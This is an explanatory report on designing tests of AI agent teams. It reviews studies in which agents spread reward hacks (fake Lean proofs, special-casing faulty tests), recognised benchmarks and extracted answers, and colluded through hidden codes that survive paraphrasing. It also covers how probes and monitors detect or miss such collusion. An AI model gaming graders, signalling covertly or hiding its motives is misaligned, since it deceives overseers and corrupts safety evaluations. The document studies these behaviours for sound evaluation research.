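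Success rates alone can't separate the effect of restricting communication from the effect of agents suspecting a test, since an agent that decides its task is artificial may put less effort into it.

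## Observations of test agents that could communicate

Isolating agents can also hide behaviour that arises only in groups. In a study published in September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind let 100 agents share their work on a set of mathematics problems. One agent found a way to cheat. Others copied it and a larger number objected, which they could do only because they saw each other's work.

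### A cheat that spread through a shared library

All 100 agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and, according to tbreak, had the same core instructions. Their task was to prove 71 statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents could communicate through a public board, private messages, and a shared library where the system stored every proof that passed an automatic grader. They could also send complaints to a feedback address, but nobody read these during the run. The instructions prohibited cheating, with zero credit as the stated penalty.

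After 57 minutes, the agents had honestly proved 37 of the statements. One agent then discovered that the grader would accept a proof even if the agent had redefined the statement's symbols to make it trivially true. The library stored these fake proofs alongside the genuine ones. Other agents opened the fake proofs to learn proof techniques, worked out the trick and used it. Later they also passed it on in private messages. Within 27 minutes, agents had submitted fake proofs for all 34 remaining statements.

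Of the 100 agents, 62 had not noticed the cheating when the problems ran out. Of the 38 that knew about the trick, 24 objected to it and 14 used it, nine readily and five after first refusing.

The five agents that changed their minds did so because of what they saw other agents do. The system locked each problem after accepting a proof for it, so honest agents kept losing problems to agents that submitted fake proofs. Clark (2026) adds in *Import AI 472* that some agents saw fake proofs pass the grader and concluded that the threatened penalty was a bluff. An agent working alone on its own copy of the 71 problems would have had neither reason to change its mind.

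One agent that objected to the cheating audited the library, warned three other agents privately and stopped working until someone restored the integrity of the run. Another confirmed the flaw on its own files, declined to use it, posted a public warning, reported the bug and quit. Several objectors proposed better checks for the grader. They detected the cheating but did not stop it. Kumari (2026) points out in *Can AI agents police each other?* that they had no power to remove a fake proof, reopen a problem or penalise anyone.

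The effect of restricting communication here would have depended on which channel the tester closed. The cheat spread mainly through the library, while the warnings spread through the board and private messages. Blocking the board and private messages but leaving the library open would have stopped the warnings while leaving open the main way the cheat spread. The shop's agents can similarly spread a cheat through their shared code. If the payments agent writes code that fools an automatic check, the other agents can read and copy it without anyone posting about it on the board.

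The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* quotes DeepMind's researchers, who argue that taking away legitimate channels only encourages agents to set up unmonitored ones. Their experiment didn't test this, since every agent had the official channels. The support comes from other incidents, such as the unsanctioned board in OpenAI's evaluations and the 18,000 posts that Clark reports agents left on a German wiki. These incidents show that agents without a channel sometimes build one, but not how often they do so or whether an official channel would have prevented it.

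### How lone agents compare

The DeepMind study had no comparison group of isolated agents, so nobody knows how many of the 14 cheaters would have cheated alone. At least one probably would have, because the agent that found the trick was working on its own proof at the time. The Next Web and tbreak report that the same behaviour appeared in independent runs, which makes a fluke unlikely, but neither gives figures for those runs. The 100 agents also influenced one another, so they provide much less evidence than 100 independent agents would.

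*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) compared agents working alone with agents in teams of 4 or 16 that could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted. The agents were given programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The rules forbade writing code specially to satisfy that test, but agents could report the fault instead. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents in teams, 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

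Contact with teammates explains only part of the difference between 7% and 94%. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions stating that code counted as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents, 30 cheated when their instructions included that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when it was left out. A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, and a single cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%. That effect is very large, but comparing the lone agents with the teams would have led a tester to overestimate it.

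Vaid also varied the team's chat separately from the record of its code. All the agents in this experiment could see a teammate's cheat, but no label showed whether the system had accepted it.

| Message in the team chat | Agents that cheated |
| :- | :- |
| None | 54 of 84 |
| The cheater recommends the cheat | 53 of 84 |
| An honest agent warns against it | 18 of 84 |

The cheater's recommendation made no difference, presumably because the agents could already find what they needed in the code. The warning cut cheating by two-thirds. Disabling chat in such a team would therefore have made the agents look worse than they did with an honest colleague present.

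Warnings worked poorly once the system had accepted a cheat. In another of Vaid's experiments, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label. DeepMind's objectors may have achieved so little because the grader had accepted fake proofs before anyone could complain about them.

These rates come from an unusual situation. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about 80% of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Still, Anderson concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups, and these results provide a measured example.

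Messages made less difference on average in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026). The experiment used seven models and gave 420 teams of three agents programming tasks that included a faulty test. A scripted fourth teammate posted that it had cheated, that it had reported the fault, or nothing at all. The agents cheated in 62.9% of cases when the teammate posted nothing, 66.2% after it said it had cheated and 55.7% after it said it had reported the fault.

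The averages are close together because several models ignored the teammate. Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated, usually before the message arrived, and never read the message. DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, cheated 78% of the time with a silent teammate, 98% after the admission and 45% after the honest report. A test without messages would have understated DeepSeek's cheating in a team with a dishonest teammate and overstated it in a team with an honest one.

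The two experiments also differed in what agents could share. Vaid's agents saw working code for their own problem, while Ozer and colleagues gave every agent a different task, so each agent read only a remark about another agent's task. Stopping agents from sharing files may therefore change a result much more than stopping them from chatting.

Ozer and colleagues told half of their teams that a human auditor would review the chat. The instructions forbade agents to discuss their tasks there. In the teams told about the auditor, 6.3% of agents did so anyway, compared with 3.2% in the others, although the researchers had expected the notice to reduce such posts. Some agents may have been trying to reach a person, since 12 of the 68 posts across all teams addressed the "team lead". Only 60 of 1,260 agents posted anything, so the estimate is rough. Still, telling agents that someone reads a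 channel can change what they write in it, even if no message is altered.

### Whether DeepMind's agents suspected a test

At least one agent, an objector, suspected a test and wrote that someone had planted the unsolved problems "to test for exploitation and alignment". The Next Web calls this guess correct, but also reports that the researchers wanted to see how agents collaborate and had not set out to test for cheating. Kumari, by contrast, says the study examined whether agents can detect and challenge rule-breaking. If The Next Web is right about the purpose, the agent recognised that it was in an experiment but misidentified what the experiment was for.

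The published accounts don't show how many agents suspected a test, or whether this objector told the others. The cheat's rapid spread therefore isn't evidence that suspicion would spread as fast. An agent can check a cheat by submitting it, but it can't easily confirm another agent's claim that the problems are bait. It's also unclear whether suspicion affected the objector's behaviour, since it demanded, as other objectors did, that the organisers take credit away from the cheaters.

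The agents did pool evidence about how strictly the grader would enforce its rules. DeepMind's agents, unlike OpenAI's, could see which submissions passed. Each fake proof in the library suggested that the threatened penalty would not be enforced, and for most of the run it was not. A channel that shows agents the results of other agents' attempts may therefore correct their beliefs about a test, and here the correct belief led some of them to cheat.

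### One agent or several on a search benchmark

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports BrowseComp results for a single agent and for a team. In the team, a lead agent divided the work among subagents that searched the web. The lead could only start subagents and could not search the web itself.

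In March 2026, Anthropic ran a better check for unintended solutions, which are correct answers the model reached without doing the intended research, such as by finding a leaked answer. The check flagged 11 in the team's results (0.87% of questions) and 3 in the single agent's (0.24%).

More searching would be enough to explain this difference, even if the subagents never conferred. Several agents searching in parallel cover more of the web, so they have more chances to come across a leak. If one agent finds a leak on 0.24% of questions, four agents searching independently would find one on about 0.9%. This explanation is an inference from how the team worked, and the system card doesn't give the number of subagents.

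The gap may also be partly due to chance. If both set-ups were equally prone to unintended solutions, 14 cases would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 3 about 6% of the time. The counts may not be fully comparable either, because Anthropic says an earlier check had missed the single agent's three cases. The unintended solutions had little effect on the team's score. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the team's 11 questions, the team still answered 8 correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

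On two questions, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was being tested, identified the benchmark and obtained the answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that the model tried the same thing on 16 other questions and failed. The article applies the rates of 0.87% for teams and 0.24% for single agents to this behaviour, but in the system card those rates cover all unintended solutions, so they can't be used to compare how often teams and single agents recognised the benchmark.

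The model's suspicion came from the questions. After hundreds of failed searches, it remarked on how oddly specific the wording was and began to consider that the question was a test. Suspicion didn't always help the model's score. The Decoder reports that in four cases, the model looked for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable answer.

Communication did play a part in one of the successful cases, where the lead agent acted on its suspicion by sending subagents to look for the benchmark. The subagents could help without sharing that suspicion. Blocking the lead's messages would have prevented this, but it would also have left the team unable to do anything, because messages are the only way to assign work in a team like this one. The shop's five agents, by contrast, could keep working if a tester closed their message board.

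### Traces left in a shared environment

Agents can also learn about one another without a messaging channel. Some commercial websites automatically create a permanent page for each search a visitor makes. When agents in Anthropic's BrowseComp runs searched these sites, their queries became web pages that later agents could find. One agent found several of these pages and correctly concluded that other AI agents had already run searches for the same puzzle.

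Biologists call coordination through traces in a shared environment *stigmergy*. Ants, for example, can follow scent trails to food without meeting each other. Likewise, the agents that left the search pages didn't need to intend a message. DeepMind's library worked similarly at first, since agents learned the cheat from stored files before anyone described it to them.

A search page that shows an earlier agent's query may give later agents a guess about the answer or a useful way to break down the question, so the runs are no longer independent. The page is also evidence of a test, because a benchmark repeats the same question many times, while few users would ask about the same obscure combination of facts. Suppose an agent finds traces of its exact question in 20% of tests and 1% of deployments. The likelihood ratio is 20, the same as for the closed board in the earlier calculation, so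 finding these traces would raise a 10% suspicion of a test to 69%. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured how much such pages raise suspicion in practice.

The traces also accumulate, because each run of a benchmark can add pages. A model tested in December may find many more than one tested in March, even if the tester changes nothing. In the shop, the refunds agent might search a supplier's website for a product that the developer invented for the test. That search could create a page for the product, which an agent in a later run could find. Giving each run a fresh copy of the shop wouldn't remove the page, because it is on the supplier's website.

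If a tester keeps an agent's memory files between runs, those notes can also carry information from one run to the next, even if each run has its own message board. According to The Next Web, the DeepMind agent that discovered the cheat saved it in its memory for future runs.

Later agents may take only a limited amount from such notes. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When the same agent continued in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat, it cheated again 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The notes passed on much less of the tendency to cheat than the full conversation did, but they came from ordinary work on a different problem. A note with the exact trick for the same problem, like the one in DeepMind's run, could be far more useful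 to the next agent.

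## Test designs that try to avoid the trade-off

Testers can limit collusion in ways that may give agents less of a clue that they are being tested than a closed message board does. Researchers have tried parts of several such designs, but nobody seems to have compared them on the same team of agents, so predicting how well they would work in the shop is partly guesswork.

### Close the channels between runs and leave the board open

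In this design, the five agents keep their message board, but the developer closes every route between runs. Each of the 100 runs has its own copy of the shop, an empty download folder and no memory files from earlier runs. A deployed team would rarely hear from another shop's team, so the lack of contact gives the agents almost no evidence that they are being tested.

In OpenAI's July 2026 tests, agents shared ways of fooling the scorer even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. A developer should therefore search the transcripts for signs of contact, such as an agent mentioning a file that exists only in another run.

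Closing a communication route between agents mostly takes engineering work, unless deployed agents need that route. For example, the refunds agent looks things up on suppliers' websites, where its searches can leave pages for later agents to find. Blocking the web would take away a tool the agent has in deployment. The developer could provide a saved copy of the websites and reset it after each run, but any search outside the saved pages would fail.

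The main objection is that the agents can still pool clues on the board. In the earlier calculation, five agents that each found a clue with a likelihood ratio of 2 put the probability of a test at 78%. The developer can weaken the clues by using a larger customer table and more varied order dates. If this cut each ratio to 1.2, the combined ratio would be about 2.5, and the agents would put the probability at only 22%. Because pooling multiplies the ratios, a small gain in realism has a large effect on an open board. But Ahlqvist and colleagues found that putting agents in their deployment harness barely helped with Claude Opus 4.8, so a ratio of 1.2 may be out of reach for the most perceptive models.

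### Apply the same restriction in deployment

If the developer also paraphrases or filters messages in deployment, the restriction is no longer a clue that the agents are being tested. The channel effect disappears too, because the test uses the same kind of channel as the real shop.

The restrictions can harm real work. Paraphrasing did so much damage in ChatDev that few shops would accept it, but other restrictions do little harm. Pairs of coding agents did almost as well without messages, and the shop has its own reasons to remove card numbers from posts.

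A developer could also close the board in a random fifth of deployments and a random fifth of tests. Agents then couldn't tell whether they were being tested from whether the board was open, and four in five customers would still have agents that could use it. But in the four-fifths of tests where the board stayed open, agents could still use it to share other clues that they were being tested.

Paraphrasing also may not stop the collusion it is meant to stop. Denamganaï (2026) reviews the evidence in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*. Roger and Greenblatt found that paraphrasing limited hidden codes to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Signalling "this is a test" takes only one bit, so two posts the length of the refunds agent's, about 180 characters each, could carry the signal. Mathew and colleagues optimised one-bit codes to survive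 paraphrasing, and the receiver still read them correctly more than 90% of the time on one set of problems.

Even a restriction that lets some communication through may be worth using in deployment despite some drawbacks, because it could also disrupt more serious collusion there, such as two agents covering up their use of the password.

### Leave messages alone and look for collusion

The developer can leave the board as it is in deployment and monitor it. The agents see nothing unusual, so the monitoring gives them no extra clue that they are being tested. A simple search would find the refunds agent's remark about a sandbox because it is in plain English, but coded messages are harder to find.

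In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) looked for collusion in the models' internal activity. They built a benchmark, NARCBench, in which most runs involve four agents. In the collusion runs, they told two of the agents to collude and gave them a private channel to plan in before the public discussion. The training scenarios were committee decisions, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. The researchers trained probes on 36 runs in which the two agents did collude.

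The researchers then tested the probes in other settings without retraining them. In a blackjack game, one agent counted cards and used a code hidden in its table talk to tell a partner when to bet more. The pair invented a new code for each game. The researchers also tested the probes on six kinds of office work, including a code review in which one reviewer deliberately ignored a planted security flaw.

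A probe scores how closely each agent's activity resembles a colluder's. Rose and colleagues tried five ways of turning the agents' activity into one verdict on the group. One takes the highest score, and another compares the two highest scores with the two lowest. The table shows the AUROC of the best method for each model (0.5 is chance).

| Model | Office work | Blackjack |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 1.00 |
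| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The office figure for GPT-OSS-20B covers only three kinds of work, because the model produced no usable collusion in the others.

Reading the table talk worked much worse. In Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, including the honest ones, when asked to look for suspicious behaviour. Even with examples from the probes' training data, a Claude Sonnet model caught only 11 of 20 colluding games.

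The probes are less dependable than they look in the table, since a tester wouldn't know in advance which method is best. For GPT-OSS-20B in blackjack, one method scored 0.99 and another 0.40, which is worse than guessing. A method with a good AUROC can also miss many cases. When Rose and colleagues allowed false alarms in only 1% of honest runs, their best method caught 38% of the collusion in office work. At those rates, if the shop's agents colluded in 5 of 100 runs, the developer could expect to catch about two of the five and raise about one false alarm.

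Detection was also harder in larger groups. With eight Qwen agents, two of them colluding, the best detection score for office work fell to 0.64. Telling the Qwen agents they were being evaluated made less difference. They still colluded, and the best average score across the new settings fell from 0.89 to 0.83.

Nobody would instruct the shop's agents to collude, so the results for uninstructed collusion matter more. Rose and colleagues ran an experiment in which two agents had to accept or reject each other's work. A character-counting bug kept the agents from sending enough information for the work to be checked properly. The researchers counted collusion in 229 of 480 rounds, and the agents stated it explicitly in only two of those. The best of the five detection methods scored 0.73, and three performed at chance.

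The researchers can't yet say whether these agents colluded on purpose or just judged badly. The limit on messages may have led the agents to approve work they couldn't check. If so, capping message length in a test could produce behaviour that looks like collusion.

The probes require access to the internal activity of every agent. A company that develops its own models has this access, as does anyone who runs open-weight models, but a shop that rents a closed model does not. Even the developer would lack access to the checkout agent's activity if that agent came from another supplier.

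Denamganaï's partner-outsider method avoids this requirement. The tester needs a log of what each agent received and the ability to run the same model again. Suppose the refunds and payments agents have agreed that a post starting with "Quick" means "leave the password alone". The tester rewords one of these posts, changing the first word but keeping the ordinary meaning, and replays it to the payments agent. The tester then does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the model that has the role and the public messages but not the private agreement. If the rewording changes what the payments agent does but not what the outsider does, the post probably contained a code.

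The method measures each agent's change with the total variation distance and subtracts the outsider's change from the partner's. Denamganaï tested it in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all running on DeepSeek v4-flash. In some markets, one seller used the first letter of its message to tell another seller whether to hold or lower its price. The difference was 0.48 to 0.59 with this code and −0.10 to −0.01 without it. A monitor that read only the first seller's messages reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets. Another, which read every seller's messages, flagged nine of the ten honest markets.

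Denamganaï had told the sellers to use the code. The method can't find codes that depend on meaning, and it may also fail when all the agents are copies of one model. If the copies would settle on the same code without discussing it, the outsider would understand it too, and the gap would disappear.

A more basic objection to all such monitoring is that detecting collusion doesn't undo its effect on the results. Suppose the agents discuss the sandbox in 30 of 100 runs. They never use the password in those 30 runs but use it in 14 of the other 70. The rate is 14% with the 30 runs included and 20% without them. The 20% figure is the better estimate if the 30 teams would otherwise have behaved like the rest. But if those teams noticed the sandbox because they inspect the customer table closely, they may also be more careful in deployment, and leaving them out would make the agents look worse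 than they are. The developer at least knows there is a problem, which closing the board would have hidden.

### Build the test from recorded work

A tester can also start from real work instead of inventing a shop. In *LURE*, Ivanov and Africa (2026) replay a realistic record of an agent at work and add the test prompt at the end. The refunds agent would see a long session, including its colleagues' posts, before coming across the password. Ivanov and Africa found these tests much harder to tell from real use than common benchmarks and synthetic tests. Editing artificial tests had helped less. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* reports only modest gains with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because deeper cues in the style and structure remained.

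OpenAI's *deployment simulation* tests a new model without adding a test prompt. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then used GPT-5.2 to compare how much real conversations, simulated ones and traditional tests looked like tests.

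| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
| :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.2 calls the transcript a test when asked | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| The model reasons about how others oversee it | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |
| The model states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

For simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

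Deployment simulation also predicted behaviour fairly well. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. However, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, and it did this 21 times as often as the simulation had predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real surroundings.

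Such differences are hard to avoid with agents, because their tools read and change things outside the conversation. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) replays agents' sessions without working tools, since the user's files are no longer there. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' output for coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. At first, a judge comparing a real continuation with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only network access. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

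A realism win rate of 11.6% implies a total variation distance of at least 0.52, by the formula given earlier. A rate of 49.5% implies a minimum distance of almost zero, though a better judge might still find differences.

These results come from replaying one model at a time. A team is harder to replay because its members answer one another. Suppose the refunds agent asked about rounding in the recorded session, and the database agent replied. If a new model takes the refunds agent's place and asks about order dates, the recorded reply no longer makes sense. The tester can stop after the new model's post, which shows how one agent acts after a realistic team discussion. That is enough for some questions, and the partner-outsider method also looks at one response at a time. But stopping there can't show whether agents pool clues, because no other agent responds to the post.

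The tester could instead let all five agents continue from the recorded moment, with a model simulating their tools. The chance of an obvious mistake would then grow with each simulated output. If 1% of outputs contain one, and the mistakes are independent, a run with 100 outputs has a 63% chance of containing at least one. The agents could also find contradictions by talking to each other, since the simulator might show the refunds agent that the shop has 3,000 customers and the database agent that it has 2,800. A shared working copy of the database would prevent this, but the developer would have to restore the shop to its recorded state before every run.

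Replay also needs records, which a new shop doesn't have. Few real sessions contain a stray password, so the tester has to add one, and the addition may look out of place. Replay can miss rare failures too. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

Some developers therefore combine replay with other evidence. Business Standard reports that Anthropic bases some test scenarios on real internal transcripts and also intends to keep monitoring its models in deployment, so that its safety case doesn't depend only on realistic tests. Monitoring can reveal collusion among agents that replay would miss, though only after release.

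### Give agents an ordinary reason for the restriction

The developer could close the message board and show the agents a notice, such as "Message board down for maintenance until 18:00". An agent given an ordinary explanation for the closure might not consider whether it is being tested.

Adding a maintenance notice to explain a closed board can make the closure stronger evidence of a test. Suppose 5% of all deployments close the board, and 2% of all deployments close it with a maintenance notice. If every test closes the board with that notice, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.02 = 50, compared with 1/0.05 = 20 for a closed board alone, because closures with the notice are rarer in deployment. If tests used the same mix of explanations as deployments, the ratio would return to 20 but go no lower.

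An explanation therefore helps only if it changes an agent's estimate of how often deployed boards close. A notice that reminds an agent how often software breaks might raise that estimate, and the earlier calculations showed how quickly a higher estimate makes a closed board weaker evidence of a test. No published experiment seems to have measured this effect. A notice could also draw attention to a restriction that the agents would otherwise have missed.

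If there is no maintenance, the notice is a lie. The developer could instead cite a real benefit of closing the board, such as any money it saves. This is better than inventing a reason, but it still misleads the agents about why the board is closed.

Models also sometimes give a true reason to hide their motive. In an experiment by Taraz and colleagues, some agents accepted an optional meeting and then cited the clash to avoid assigning their user to work with a particular colleague. The researchers examined the reasoning in 14 such runs. In 13, the agent refused to invent a reason but thought it acceptable to use a true one in this way. Such a model may recognise when a developer does the same.

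The damage could also outlast the test. Descriptions of tests can end up in the training data of later models, which may learn that a maintenance notice means a test. A deployed agent might then ignore a genuine notice, or decide that its customers aren't real. Taraz and colleagues cite a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on agents that repeatedly reasoned they might be in a simulation and so dismissed evidence that they were dealing with real people.

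The developer can avoid lying by scheduling real maintenance equally often in tests and in deployment. But then the real shop also loses its board from time to time, so the developer is again restricting deployed agents and losing some of their work.

### The missing experiment

A randomised experiment could measure how suspicious a restriction makes agents, and whether an explanation reduces that suspicion. The developer would randomly assign teams to four versions of the shop, with the same tasks, instructions, other tools and time limits in each.

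| Board | Without a notice | With a notice |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Open | The board works as in deployment | "The board was down for maintenance yesterday" |
| Closed | The board doesn't work | "The board is down for maintenance today" |

The open board with a notice is there because any notice might make agents suspicious, whatever it is about.

The researchers would count the agents that state a suspicion, and a person would check the automatic counts. Stated suspicion is only a lower bound on awareness, so they would also measure the realism win rate, which Ahlqvist and colleagues think is probably closer to an upper bound. To measure behaviour, they would record whether each team uses the password.

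Comparing the two closed versions would help separate the suspicion effect from the channel effect, because neither team has a board. If the notice makes agents less suspicious and they use the password more often, suspicion was probably holding them back. This reasoning fails if the notice changes behaviour in another way, for instance if agents put off risky steps until the board returns.

Suppose 10% of agents state a suspicion with an open board and 20% do with a closed one. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% *power*) at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent agents needed in each version is

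(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

or about 200. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

But agents on the same team aren't independent. One post about a sandbox can make all five suspicious. The required number of agents therefore has to grow by a factor called the *design effect*, which depends on the team size m and the correlation ρ between teammates:

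1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3

If the correlation between teammates is 0.5, each version needs about 600 agents, or 120 teams, and the whole experiment needs 2,400 agents, or 480 teams. The 0.5 is a guess, but a small pilot could estimate the correlation. Each version would need 40 teams if teammates were independent and 200 if they always agreed. The correlation is probably higher when the board is open, because suspicion can spread there.

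Testing whether the notice works takes more teams. Suppose suspicion is 20% with a closed board and no notice, and 10% in the other three versions, so the notice cancels the whole effect of closing the board. Confirming this would take about 340 independent agents per version, or about 200 teams.

Changes in behaviour may be even harder to detect, because each team provides only one result. In the earlier example, the team used the password in 20% of runs in deployment and 12% in the test. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 325 teams per version. An experiment with 120 teams could therefore show that a closed board makes agents more suspicious but fail to detect a change in behaviour large enough to mislead the developer.

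Two models accounted for most of the suspicion in the workplace study by Taraz and colleagues, so researchers should either test each model separately or spread the models evenly across the four versions. The shop would also need to be fairly realistic, because if 95% of agents already suspected a test with the board open, closing the board could add at most five percentage points.
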